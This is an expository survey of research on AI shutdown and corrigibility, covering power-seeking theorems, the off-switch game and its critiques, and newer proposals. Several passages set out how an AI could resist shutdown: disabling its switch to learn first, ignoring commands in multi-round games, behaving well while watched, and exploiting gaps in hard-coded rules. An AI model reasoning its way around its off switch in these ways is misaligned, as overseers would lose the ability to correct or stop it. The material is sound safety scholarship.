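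Suppose a trained agent must choose between shutting down and carrying on in a situation it never met in training. Shuffling the rewards of states the agent never visited in training doesn't affect how well a goal fits that training. If shutting down is optimal under some compatible goal, shutdown must have a larger reward than any state the agent could visit repeatedly, since the agent collects the shutdown reward only once. Swapping the shutdown reward with that of one of those repeatable states makes carrying on optimal. With *n* repeatable states, a share of *n*/(*n* + 1) of the compatible goals avoid shutdown, which is three-quarters for three states and 99% for 99 states.

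A state counts towards *n* only if its discounted visits add up to more than one. If the agent needs ten steps to reach a state and can then stay there, the visits add up to about 3.9 when γ is 0.9, but only about 0.7 when γ is 0.8. The result is therefore strongest for agents that weight the distant future heavily.

Krakovna and Kramar explicitly state their simplifying assumptions, including that the agent can't return from the new situation to any state it knew in training, and that training picks a goal at random from the compatible set. Their result depends mostly on the second, which amounts to assuming that training has no influence on what an agent values in new situations. CoinRun shows that training can leave those values partly undetermined, but the CoinRun agent learned to reach the end of the level, a goal closely related to what its designers wanted rather than an arbitrary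 one.

### Counting the ways to be switched off

The count at the fork also depends on how the modeller divides the world into states. Suppose room A represents shutdown, and a more detailed model records whether the robot's light is red, green or blue when it shuts down. There are now three shutdown states and three other rooms. Of the 720 ways to assign six different rewards, 360 favour shutdown and 360 favour the other rooms, so neither side has a majority any more, even though the robot is the same.

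Turner and Tadepalli describe a similar problem in *Montezuma's Revenge*. Suppose that the player has five possible first moves and all of them are fatal except climbing down a ladder. The count favours the four fatal moves by at least four to one if rewards depend on the move, but it favours climbing down if they depend on where the player ends up.

Some early readers asked what would happen if rewards attached to entire histories of the universe instead of states. They suspected, as did Turner, that random goals of this kind might show no instrumental convergence. He replied that the reward functions people write are much simpler. They usually add up over time and depend on what the agent observes, and he thought a larger share of such goals would favour power. This is plausible, but the argument then has to assume something about the agent's goals.

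Thorstad uses the same weakness to construct a safety measure. The measure replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can move through freely but never leave, filled with harmless activities such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere, so the theorem implies that entering it tends to be optimal. Thorstad thinks defenders of the theorems must then either accept this conclusion, which gives them an easy fix for the danger, or say that a sophisticated agent would see all the sheep-counting states as much the same. If they say this, they can no longer infer much from the fact that shutdown is one state and staying on is many.

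The best reply comes from Turner and Tadepalli's treatment of the game. They also consider rewards that assign points to items, such as a key or a sword, and they shuffle the points among the items instead of shuffling rewards among all possible screens. Adding a thousand screens without items then wouldn't change the count. If real agents have goals about things like keys, money or coffee, they have no reason to prefer Dreamland, and staying switched on still helps with most of those goals. But someone then has to specify which features of the world an agent's goals concern, because the theorem doesn't.

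### Random desires

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow imagines a superintelligence called Sia whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. He found that rationality alone would bias Sia towards acts that leave less to chance, preserve her present desires, and give her more choices later. He found no such bias towards survival, self-improvement, new technology or resources, which are the other items on Bostrom's list.

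Gallow proves that in a one-off decision between any two acts, random desires are as likely to favour one as the other. The fork shows that this is compatible with Turner and colleagues' result, though it can look like a refutation. Room A has a higher reward than B in 12 of the 24 assignments, and the same is true for C and D, but it has a higher reward than all three in only six. An online reader of Gallow's draft made a similar objection, arguing that nearly all the best plans could begin with "improve technology" even if each of any two plans was equally likely to be the better one. The bias towards more choices that Gallow describes is, in effect, the theorem's central result. He disagrees mainly about whether to call it power-seeking.

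Like Thorstad, Gallow separates what would be useful to have from what is worth pursuing, and he has good reasons for doing so. If Sia wants only to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, gathering resources would just delay the delivery. When critics objected to the probability distribution he had used for Sia's desires, Gallow asked which one they thought he should use instead. He had picked the most natural one he could think of and believed it was charitable to the thesis.

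Tarsney tried to avoid assuming a particular distribution. He assumes only that every outcome has the same prospects of being good or bad for the agent, that no goals are ruled out in advance, and that the agent isn't indifferent to everything. He uses a decision tree with arbitrary values for the final outcomes instead of an MDP, so the agent need not add up rewards over time. On his account, an agent has more power if it can bring about a wider range of probability distributions over outcomes.

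Tarsney proves that a random agent is more likely to choose one position over another if the first offers everything the second does and more. If the first also extends the agent's range in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it. Tarsney uses this to argue that agents will tend to choose survival, an argument Gallow could not find. A living agent can usually get the same result as a dead one by doing nothing, so survival offers whatever death offers and typically more. Tarsney admits that this argument requires some idealization.

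He also proves that there is no complete ranking of positions by power that predicts what random agents will choose. Take four possible outcomes and two positions. In the first, the agent can eliminate any one outcome, and the other three then have equal chances. In the second, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2, and each of the others then has a chance of 1/6. Tarsney describes two kinds of agent that would disagree about which position is better:

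| | Eliminate one outcome | Boost one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: three outcomes worth 1, one worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please: one outcome worth 1, three worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Neither position is more powerful for both agents. To predict which one a random agent is more likely to choose, we need to know whether most agents are easy or hard to please, and we can't infer that from our ignorance of their goals.

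Real choices usually involve trade-offs of this kind, so Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence may predict little about an AI with many rivals of similar strength. He makes an exception for an agent with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome it liked. Such power beats nearly every alternative for nearly any goal, so the gaps in the ranking hardly matter. An agent might still decline it if it had to give up a lot to get it, or if it already expected to get most of what it wanted. Tarsney thinks the tendency could be worrying without being overwhelming, because a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent seeks power would be bad enough.

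### Robbing an old lady

Gallow and Tarsney both leave open whether real goals resemble random ones, and Thorstad focuses his criticism on this question. He first argues that the theorems show at most that a system already trying to disempower humanity would resist people's attempts to switch it off, not that AI systems would try to disempower humanity. He calls this premise shifting.

Defenders of the theorems can answer that the shutdown result matters even if nobody wants to disempower anyone. The count covers goals of every kind, including harmless ones, and Turner and colleagues presented it as a problem for designers who plan to deactivate an agent if it misbehaves. That answer is fair as far as human control is concerned, but it doesn't show that a machine that won't switch off will take over the world. Turner and colleagues supported that step only with their conjecture about resources.

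Thorstad's deeper objection is that an agent acts on the values it has, and permutations of those values have no influence on it. The count would matter only if the agent had come close to having different values. Thorstad considers a choice between helping an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. He would rob her if the two values were swapped, but it isn't luck that he doesn't. Adding blackmail at −150 and murder at −500 to his options makes him no more likely to commit a crime. Yet there are now 24 ways to assign the four values, and 18 of them favour a crime, the same count as at the fork.

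Krakovna and Kramar's model suggests the best response to Thorstad's argument. Thorstad's upbringing taught him how to treat old ladies, so his values there are secure, but the worry about AI concerns situations that training did not cover. Many goals may fit the training equally well, and nobody has checked in those situations which one the system acquired. Thorstad expects broad training to reduce this problem. He asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible, then asked if it would give every living person tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

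The refusal is evidence that a language model can understand the problem with a badly stated goal, which a simple game-playing agent could not. It is weak evidence about what a system would do when acting on its own over a long period, since a system can know the right answer without acting on it. Still, Thorstad is right that the theorems can't settle the matter, because they treat all permutations alike, and he and his opponents disagree about which ones training makes likely.

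### Turner changes his mind

The most severe judgment on the theorems came from Turner himself. By 2022 he had concluded that he had misunderstood what reward does in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trying things and receiving a score. Textbooks often describe the system as an agent that seeks to maximize reward. In the methods engineers use with modern neural networks, however, reward helps determine how strongly and in which direction each update changes the network, making it more or less likely to repeat what it just did. The network doesn't automatically adopt its designers' reward function as its goal. If it is trained with high scores for fetching coffee, it may end up with a goal that involves coffee, or the kitchen, or pleasing whoever is watching, or it may have nothing much like a goal.

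Turner and Tadepalli warned in a footnote that they had used "reward function" loosely when they implied that it describes a trained agent's goals. Turner later wrote that the 2021 paper makes this mistake very strongly and its sequel less so. He said the idea that reinforcement learning creates reward maximizers had led him to misdirect thousands of hours into proving power-seeking theorems. He also conceded that, in their exchange, Ngo had been right about optimal policies, and wrote that not listening had been a serious error that made his work much less useful.

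He gave up the assumption that the reward function in the model corresponds to the goal of a trained network, but he didn't retract any of the proofs. He still liked the mathematics and thought the proofs revealed something interesting about agents that use internal goals to make plans. He later criticized counting arguments about scheming on similar grounds, and described two of his own papers as irrelevant counting arguments. By September 2024 he was less pessimistic about the technical side of alignment, though he still worried about people misusing AI or deliberately building autonomous agents for large projects.

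Turner's claim is only that training doesn't guarantee a reward-seeking network. Training could still produce one, and the theorems could still be relevant to some trained systems. If a network does acquire a goal and plans ahead, the shuffling argument applies to that goal, which is how Krakovna and Kramar used it. They cite Turner's point about reward in their introduction and thank him for his feedback.

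### Where the argument went

Researchers on both sides now accept a good deal of the mathematics. Gallow found the bias towards more choices by a different method, and Tarsney names Turner and colleagues' definitions as the closest precedent for his own. Gallow and Thorstad both ask what goals a machine would have and how far it would go to achieve them, rather than trying to revive LeCun and Zador's argument from instinct.

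People who worry about catastrophe still use the results, usually with an added argument about training. Krakovna and Kramar built on them directly, and Tarsney defends a "kernel of truth" in them without claiming that real AI systems will have random goals. Thorstad cites them as the leading example of a formal argument that fails to establish what the case for catastrophe requires. Turner has moved closer to the critics, but he attributes this to a better understanding of reinforcement learning, not to his own model.

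A person's view of the theorems may reveal little about their view of the danger. Ngo, for example, rejected the focus on optimal policies from the start, but he also co-wrote *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), which argues that many goals give AI systems an incentive to seek power. It also argues that training would reinforce such goals. A system that wanted power and expected its supervisors to penalize bad behaviour would behave well while they were watching. It would then earn high reward, which would strengthen the goals that had led it to behave well.

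That argument depends on what happens inside a network during training, which Turner and colleagues' models leave out. The dispute has therefore shifted from survival instincts to which goals training produces. The figure of 18 out of 24 settles that question only if training is equally likely to produce each goal.

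## The off-switch game

The coffee MDP and the power-seeking theorems both start with an agent that has a fixed reward function. Russell thought the fixed reward function was itself the mistake, and he had worked on a model of the alternative before he argued with LeCun in 2019. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Russell and a fourth Berkeley researcher asked whether a robot would leave its off switch alone if it aimed to do what a person wants but was unsure what that was.

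"The Off-Switch Game" proves that, under certain conditions, a robot would let a human switch it off. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), Stuart Russell's group at the University of California, Berkeley, argued at length about those conditions with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose researchers had led the 2015 work on corrigibility.

### Three choices

The robot is considering an action that is worth *U* to the person. The person knows *U*, but the robot has only a probability for each value it might take. The robot moves first and has three choices:

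- Act at once, bypassing the person, for a payoff of *U*.
- Switch itself off, for a payoff of 0.
- Defer, which means proposing the action and waiting. The person either lets it go ahead, for a payoff of *U*, or switches the robot off, for a payoff of 0.

The robot and the person receive the same payoff, so the robot has nothing to gain at the person's expense. A rational person who knows *U* allows the action if *U* is positive and presses the switch if it is negative. Deferring therefore yields whichever is larger, *U* or 0, which mathematicians write as max(*U*, 0). This can never be less than *U* and can never be less than 0. The same must be true of the averages:

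E[max(*U*, 0)] ≥ max(E[*U*], 0)

Here E means the average over everything the robot thinks *U* might be. The left side is the value of deferring, and the right side is the value of the better of the other two choices. If the robot thinks *U* could be either positive or negative, deferring is strictly better.

Suppose that *U* is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once has an expected value of 6 − 4 = 2. Deferring has an expected value of 6, because the person allows the action if it is good and blocks it if it is bad. The robot therefore gains 4 points by deferring, even though it already expected the action to be beneficial.

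In the coffee MDP, by contrast, the chance that the person presses the switch doesn't depend on what the coffee is worth, so a press gives the robot no information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to a lightning strike. If a person in their game pressed the switch at random, deferring would never beat the best of the other choices. Their robot has a reason to keep its switch only because it treats the person's decision as evidence about *U*. It prefers to leave the switch working, whereas Soares and colleagues had at best made their agent indifferent to the button.

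The off-switch game is an assistance game, a model in which a person and a machine share a goal that only the person knows. Hadfield-Menell explained assistance games on the podcast AXRP in 2021 by comparing them with inverse reinforcement learning, a method that infers a person's reward function from their behaviour. A robot that watched someone's morning routine and adopted that person's rewards as its own would wash its own face and try to drink coffee. In an assistance game, it would have the coffee ready for the person. The person also knows the robot is watching and may act differently to teach it.

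### People who press the wrong button

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues did not expect people to be perfectly rational. They gave the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, and wrote that it would be irresponsible for the car to show the toddler a big red off switch.

In the numerical example, suppose that the person makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad. A good action now goes ahead with probability 1 − *e*, and a bad one slips through with probability *e*. Deferring is worth 6(1 − *e*) − 4*e*, or 6 − 10*e*. This beats acting at once only if *e* is below 0.4. The robot becomes much less tolerant of mistakes as its confidence grows:

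| Robot's confidence that *U* = +10 | Act at once | Defer | Deferring wins if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 − 10*e* | *e* < 0.4 |
| 90% | 8 | 9 − 10*e* | *e* < 0.1 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 − 10*e* | *e* < 0.01 |

When the possible gain and loss are the same size, as they are here, a robot that favours acting will defer only if it thinks the person is less likely to be wrong than it is.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derived a more general formula. They assumed that the robot's belief about *U* follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². They wrote π(*U*) for the probability that the person allows an action worth *U*, and π′ for how steeply that probability rises as *U* increases. The robot's incentive to defer is then

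Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| Pr(*C*)

where *C* is the event that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is large when the robot is very unsure and the person's choices closely follow *U*. The second is what the robot would expect to lose if the person overruled it for no reason. If the person presses at random, π′ is zero and only the loss remains.

Making the robot more uncertain than its evidence warrants reduces its value to people, because it will defer to them even when its own judgment is better. In simulations, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and that adding more reduced its usefulness by a larger amount when it had more actions to choose from. They concluded that too much uncertainty will make a robot ineffective, though too little will make it hard to correct.

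### Fully updated deference

A robot that watches a person will grow more confident about *U*, but the person's error rate may not change. Suppose the person errs 5% of the time. At 60% confidence, the robot defers because it expects 5.5 from deferring and 2 from acting. At 99% confidence, it expects 9.4 from deferring and 9.8 from acting, so it acts without deferring.

If the robot is right 99% of the time, the person benefits when it acts without deferring. But if it has a wrong model of how people's behaviour relates to what they want, it might be right only half the time when it assigns 99% probability to being right. Acting is then actually worth 0 and deferring 4.5. The robot still calculates 9.8 for acting and 9.4 for deferring, so it acts without deferring in the situation where the person most needs the switch.

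Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, described a version of this problem in *Problem of fully updated deference*, an entry on Arbital, a website of technical explanations. He added that a capable robot would foresee the change, so it would not need to wait until it was confident before resisting. It could avoid shutdown now, learn what it needs to know, and act later.

This could happen in the game if the robot had a fourth choice, which is to disable the switch, watch the person until its own judgement is 99% accurate, and then decide. That choice is worth (0.6 × 0.99 × 10) − (0.4 × 0.01 × 10) = 5.9, compared with 5.5 for deferring to a person who errs 5% of the time, so the robot disables the switch while it is still only 60% sure. If the person never errs, deferring is worth 6 and the fourth choice can't beat it.

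In Yudkowsky's own example, the AI has more to lose. It thinks one of three goals is right and begins to pursue the first. When its programmers walk towards the shutdown button, it concludes that the right goal must be the second or third. A compromise between those two might serve both badly, so shutting down could be better than compromising, because people know which goal is right and will pursue it themselves. But the AI would do better still by staying on, finding out which of the two is right, and pursuing it more effectively than people could.

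Making the right goal harder to learn doesn't help keep the AI deferential. The AI defers only because it believes that people's behaviour depends on the right goal, and if that belief is right, it can learn the goal by watching them. If it can learn nothing from their behaviour, it has no reason to defer to them. If some uncertainty can never go away, the AI averages over the remaining possibilities, which is the same as having a fixed goal.

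Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had noted part of this in their conclusion. They called it an important limitation that the robot learns about *U* only from the person's decision. With other sources of information, they wrote, the robot might have reason to disable its switch, learn, and then decide. The two groups therefore agreed early on that the theorem did not cover this case.

### Missing features and a sign error

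In 2017, researchers on both sides studied what happens when the robot's model of the person is wrong. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) began with the example of a self-driving car, which should yield to an owner who takes over because it is going too fast in the snow, but shouldn't let a child switch it to manual by accident. In their model, the robot estimates a person's preferences from a series of orders. They proved that the best possible robot obeys every order only if the person is perfectly rational. Otherwise, a robot that has the right model can do better by sometimes disobeying.

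Milli and colleagues then gave the robot a wrong model. Suppose a person cares about a coffee's taste, price and temperature, but the robot knows only about taste and price. If the person orders it to throw away a cheap, delicious cup because the coffee is scalding hot, the robot will misread the order. In simulations with ten features, robots that lacked some of them disobeyed more than they should have, and sometimes did worse than a robot that obeyed blindly. Robots with extra, irrelevant features were more obedient than necessary but still did well. The researchers concluded that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but until then designers should "err on the side of obedience".

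"Should Robots be Obedient?" also proposes a way to detect when a robot's model of a person's preferences is wrong. One common method of estimating preferences should almost always agree with the first order a person gives. The robot could obey for a while and check how often its method would have agreed. If it would have agreed too rarely, the model is probably missing something and the robot should keep obeying.

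Ryan Carey, whose work MIRI supported, looked for cases where even a check like this would fail. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017), he gave a robot a choice between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability, depending on the person's preferences. In one case out of ten, the programmers have also made a sign error, so the robot reads −50 as +54. A robot with this error takes the risky action whatever anyone tells it, because 2 and 54 are both greater than 1. The person therefore loses 50 points in 5% of cases, an average loss of 2.5 across all cases, in a game where they can never gain more than 2.

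Adding a shutdown command changes nothing, because the faulty robot has no incentive to follow it. A hard-coded rule that forces the robot to obey the command helps, because the person can order the safe action and then shut the robot down if it goes the wrong way. The payoff is 1 with a working robot and 0 with a faulty one, for an average of 0.9. But if there is a route where the rule doesn't apply, the faulty robot takes it.

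Carey also tried rewarding the robot for shutting down. If the reward is large, even robots that are working properly shut down instead of doing their tasks. If the reward exactly matches what the robot would have received by continuing, a slight penalty for avoiding the button is enough to make it accept shutdown, and a slight gain is enough to make it avoid the button.

Carey imagined a robot that passes the check proposed by Milli and colleagues even though it can't tell a better action from a worse one and treats them as the same. After watching the person choose the better action, the robot concludes that it predicted them perfectly, then performs the worse one forever. If the better action was shutting down, nobody can stop it.

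Carey accepted that the Berkeley theorems apply if the robot's prior (the probabilities it starts with) and its reward function contain no errors. But an off switch is for when something has gone wrong, so he thought the theorems were "no substitute for a working shutdown button". He wanted a small module that programmers could verify separately and that would still work if the rest of the system were faulty. Even so, he thought it "quite feasible" to describe such a system as an assistance game.

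These results narrowed the dispute. Milli and colleagues had found that a robot with a faulty model can be less obedient than it should be, and Carey's examples showed this more starkly. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a research agenda, cited Carey as showing that a system can still resist correction if its uncertainty about the reward is badly specified. The groups continued to disagree about how worrying this was.

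### Russell and Yudkowsky in 2022

Scott Alexander tried to explain the argument in an October 2022 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference*. He imagined an AI that has learned the wrong lesson about people and wants to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. People try to shut it down, pointing out that it doesn't yet know the colour. It asks them, they say red, and it kills everyone and makes red paperclips. The AI was uncertain about the colour and learned it from people, but it was never uncertain about whether to make paperclips.

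Russell and Yudkowsky both replied, and Alexander published the exchange. Russell objected that the AI in the story is completely certain of something terrible, which could happen only if its designers gave it a prior in which people want paperclips in one of three colours and every other possibility has probability zero. In the off-switch game, he said, the AI proposes an action and lets people decide unless it already knows what they will decide. He treated "do nothing, keep observing" as the proposed action in MIRI's example, and argued that the AI has a reason to ask unless observing is guaranteed to be harmless, in which case there is no problem.

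Yudkowsky answered that an AI would stop asking once it no longer expected to learn enough to justify asking, even if it was still uncertain. He thought any learning rule people currently know how to state would, by that point, lead to a goal so far from human values that pursuing it would destroy everything people care about. The AI could foresee that it would eventually act on what it had learned, and it would defend itself until then.

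They also disagreed about how closely the AI's final goal has to match the right one. Russell suggested that if the goal were only 0.1% off, people might get at least 99.9% of the possible value, which would probably be far more than they could achieve by themselves. Alexander had argued in his post that even a 0.1% difference would give the AI a reason to resist shutdown. Both claims can be true, because an AI could refuse to let anyone correct the last 0.1% and still be very good for people.

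Alexander had also complained that assistance games merely replace the problem of writing down human values with that of writing down a rule for learning them. Russell replied that if he were asked for the square root of a trillion-digit number, having an algorithm to find it would be real progress. Yudkowsky agreed that a rule for learning values is probably much simpler than the values themselves. But he argued that although people would never need to switch off an AI with a perfect rule, it wouldn't let them do so. If the designers left out a line of code, he said, the AI would stop them from adding it.

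Alexander thought the disagreement depended on whether the AI could end up with a wrong model of human preferences that nobody could correct. In his view, everything Russell said made sense if this couldn't happen, and everything Yudkowsky said made sense if it could. This seems right, and it explains why the game could not settle the matter. The proof assumes a robot whose beliefs about *U* are sound, and Russell and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether engineers could build such a robot.

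### When a machine should say no

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who has worked on assistance games with Russell, gave a different reply. He agreed that an AI in an assistance game might not let people turn it off, but this didn't trouble him. He argued that even parents devoted to their toddler's interests shouldn't kill themselves when the toddler, in a rage, wishes they were dead. He also didn't mind that the AI would eventually pursue a fixed goal. In his view, people fear fixed goals because they expect to get them wrong, but an AI with billions of years ahead of it would lose little by spending a thousand of them learning one more fact about what people want.

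All of this assumes that the designers have correctly specified what people might want and how their behaviour reveals it. Shah said nobody knows how to do this. He described assistance games as "math poetry about what we want", meaning that they express an aim without explaining how to achieve it. Another researcher pointed out that if engineers did build such a system directly, its refusal to switch off would leave much less room for error. Shah agreed but doubted that a small error would make a system comfortable with murder, since there is plenty of evidence that people don't want to be murdered.

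Hadfield-Menell had made a similarly modest claim on AXRP a year before Alexander's post. He called assistance games primarily an analytical tool rather than a recipe. Building a current AI system as the solution to an assistance game would not, he said, meaningfully reduce the risk of human extinction by itself, because existing methods can't track the kinds of uncertainty that a dangerously capable system would need to track. He thought the theory was more useful for identifying worthwhile research, such as better ways to estimate uncertainty about what people want.

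Deep learning widens the gap. Shah noted that many different networks could do equally well in training, but only some would reason about what people want in the way the game requires. Russell had told Alexander that future systems might combine deep learning with parts that engineers program directly, as some game-playing systems already do. Shah instead expected very capable AI to come from scaled-up deep learning, so he didn't work on assistance games.

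Nobody in this argument challenged the inequality or claimed that a robot with a badly wrong model of people would reliably defer. Yudkowsky and Carey therefore considered the game inadequate as a theory of off switches, since people need an off switch mainly when the robot's model is wrong. Shah, and to some extent Russell, saw the game as a description of what a good assistant would do. On that view, refusing to shut down is a fault only if the assistant has misunderstood the person.

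An online reader of the original paper suggested that the confusion arises partly because the mathematics applies to any choice between two options, not just to being switched off. An off switch ordinarily means hardware that the machine can't override, but the robot in the game can choose whether its switch works.

### More than one round

In *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* (2022), Freedman and Gleave tested the result by changing its assumptions one at a time. CIRL (cooperative inverse reinforcement learning) is the original name for assistance games.

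The original game lasts for one round. Suppose it lasts for 100 instead, and the robot has two possible actions, one bad and one good. It proposes the bad one, and the person tells it to shut down. If the robot obeys, it loses 99 chances to propose something better, so it ignores the command, does nothing for the rest of that round and proposes the good action in the next. It does this even though the person is rational and it has understood them correctly. Freedman and Gleave found that letting the person also say "wait" fixes this. A rational person says "wait" when a better action is available, so the robot has no reason to ignore a real command to shut down.

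They found similar problems when people make mistakes or when asking takes effort. People are bad at judging long plans, so the robot could ask about one small step at a time. But a household robot would be impractical if it asked whether to shut down before picking up each mug. If every question takes effort, the best robot will sometimes act without asking.

Freedman and Gleave warned against relying on the theorem in real systems, since such reasonable changes could break it. They were more encouraged by how their robots failed, because a robot that ignored a shutdown command usually paused or looked for more information and rarely went ahead with the plan the person had just rejected. They suggested that researchers define an approximate kind of corrigibility.

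A commenter objected that human irrationality is a problem mainly when the robot misunderstands it, because a robot that knows exactly how people are irrational can still learn from them. One author agreed that the problem was severe and thought it could not be eliminated without fully simulating human minds. The exchange was another step towards agreement on when deference fails, and it returned to the question that had divided Russell and Yudkowsky.

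### When the machine knows something too

The person in the original game knows everything that matters, but a very capable AI would often know things that its users don't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, a 2025 conference paper by Garber, Subramani and colleagues, therefore gives each side some private information. Russell was again a co-author.

In their main example, a person asks an AI assistant to delete some files. The person's computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, with equal chances, and only the person knows which. The assistant writes some code, which is equally likely to be in an old style or a modern one, and only the assistant knows which. Running the code has these payoffs:

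| | Old-style code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, a person with version 1.0 should say no, since the average of +3 and −5 is negative, and a person with version 2.0 should say yes. The average payoff is (0 + 0 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1. If the assistant instead runs old-style code without asking and asks only about modern code, the average payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 7/4. Both players are rational and want the same thing, but the best strategy requires the assistant to act without asking the person half the time.

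The assistant asks only about modern code, so the person also learns which kind it is from whether the assistant asks. Garber and colleagues showed that the assistant can safely defer every time if it knows nothing useful that the person doesn't. Between the extremes, they constructed a similar game in which, surprisingly, telling the person more about their own computer makes the assistant ask less often. In other games, letting the assistant send more messages has the same effect.

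The example doesn't address fully updated deference, because the game ends after one decision. Garber and colleagues cite Yudkowsky's entry as a reason to study longer games. But their example does raise a new question for the Berkeley side. The best-known earlier failures involved people who made mistakes, machines with a faulty model, or games with several rounds or a penalty for asking. In this example, the assistant acts without asking in a single-round game that has none of those problems.

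This isn't obviously bad, since the person ends up with a payoff of 7/4 instead of 1. Garber and colleagues answered that a model's payoff may not capture everything a person cares about, so a strategy that maximizes it could still be undesirable. That concern is reasonable, but it comes from outside the game, which defines the payoff as correct.

### A hotel booking

In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, the philosopher Sven Neth (2025) questions the assumptions about how the robot reasons. In an example adapted from Russell, an assistant called Rob is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking could be worth anything from −10 to 90 to her, with all values equally likely, so booking at once is worth 40 on average. If Rob asks first and Alice always answers correctly, there is a 90% chance that she says yes, and the booking is then worth 45 on average. Asking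 is therefore worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5.

The advantage of asking is so small that even a low probability of error eliminates it. Suppose Alice's answer is wrong with probability ε, because Rob mishears her or she isn't honest with him or with herself. Asking is then worth 40.5 − 41ε, so Rob should book without asking if ε is greater than about 1.2%.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already shown that deferring can be worse than acting when the person's choices are noisy. Neth used the example to question their explanation of why the robot defers. They had compared it to a well-known theorem that free information never makes a rational decision-maker worse off. But when ε is 2%, Rob would still be willing to hear Alice's answer and would book the hotel whatever she said. The theorem therefore gives Rob a reason to learn from Alice, but not a reason to obey her.

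Even that theorem requires Rob to maximize expected value and be certain of updating its beliefs correctly. Under some theories of rational choice, which give extra weight to the worst outcomes, an agent may refuse free information because it might be misleading. Real systems can also at best approximate exact updating, because it is so hard to compute. An AI that knew this about itself could sometimes have a good reason to avoid learning.

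Neth's most important objection is that specifying the robot's prior is presumably as hard as specifying its reward function. Designers made robots uncertain about people's preferences because they could not write down a correct reward function. But once people can send misleading signals, whether the robot defers depends on its initial beliefs about those preferences. Carey and Yudkowsky had made closely related arguments, so Neth's objection narrowed the dispute by showing how little noise it takes for the prior to matter. Neth's questions about risk and updating were largely new to the dispute. Neth still thought the broad idea of teaching machines as we go could be right, but that it needed better foundations.

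### Other ways to build a switch

By 2026, researchers could treat the conditions for deference as almost common knowledge. *The Veto Variable* (2026) lists three: the machine has well-calibrated uncertainty about the goal, the person's interventions are a good enough guide to that goal, and the machine has no better way to get the same information. The list combines points from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' paper with later criticisms of it.

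Several recent proposals therefore try to do without uncertainty. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that the off-switch result works only for an AI that is already trying to satisfy a person's preferences, which nobody knows how to guarantee, and offers a method meant to make any goal corrigible. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) starts from Garber and colleagues' game but gives the machine separate rewards for safe behaviour. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) models when a person with limited time should check on a machine that doesn't try to learn the person's reward function. These proposals don't settle the argument about priors, but aim to make the off switch work regardless of the answer.

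Other researchers have kept the idea that a machine can learn something from a shutdown request. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats the shutdown problem as a special case of an assistance game. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that an agent that cares about people's preferences would not be indifferent between respecting a shutdown request and blocking it. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) gives both sides private information, as Garber and colleagues did, and adds a penalty for asking.

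Lazarski and Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, found that a machine can be uncertain and willing to learn but still impossible to correct. In their example, a person and a robot take turns adding blocks to build one of two Tetris shapes. With two blocks already stacked, a person who wants an L can place the next one on top or at the side, but a person who wants the other shape must place it at the side. The robot's standard method assumes that people place blocks only to make progress on the shape, so it treats someone who wants an L as equally likely to do either.

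If the robot starts with probability *b* that the person wants the other shape, seeing a block at the side raises this to 2*b*/(1 + *b*). When *b* is 0.2, the new probability is only 1/3, so the robot still considers an L more likely and finishes one. It would also have built an L if the person had put the block on top. Whenever *b* is below 1/3, a person who wants the other shape cannot prevent the L with any move, however rational the robot believes they are.

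Lazarski and Fisac solve this by having the robot assume the person is trying to teach it. Someone who wanted an L would have put the block on top, because that would have made their goal obvious. A block at the side is therefore strong evidence for the other shape. They proved that, in a certain class of assistance games, a robot that reasons this way learns the person's goal in one step, whatever it believed at the start.

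This partly answers the worry about priors, since a robot that starts with the wrong odds can now correct them. Some researchers had doubted that robots should assume people are trying to teach them, because people don't always do so. Lazarski and Fisac reply that the assumption makes the robot more responsive to what people do, even when it is inaccurate. But the proof requires the person's goal to be on the robot's list of possibilities, so it doesn't help someone who wants a third shape that the robot has never considered. That case is much closer to what Yudkowsky was worried about.

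## AI Safety Gridworlds

Researchers can solve the off-switch game on paper, without training a robot to play it. In 2017, Leike and colleagues at DeepMind published a set of toy environments in which people could train a learning algorithm and watch what it did. They wrote that AI safety still had no general consensus on its research problems. Shared tests had sped up other parts of machine learning, as the ImageNet collection of labelled pictures did for image recognition, and the team hoped that a shared set of safety problems would at least make the discussion more concrete.

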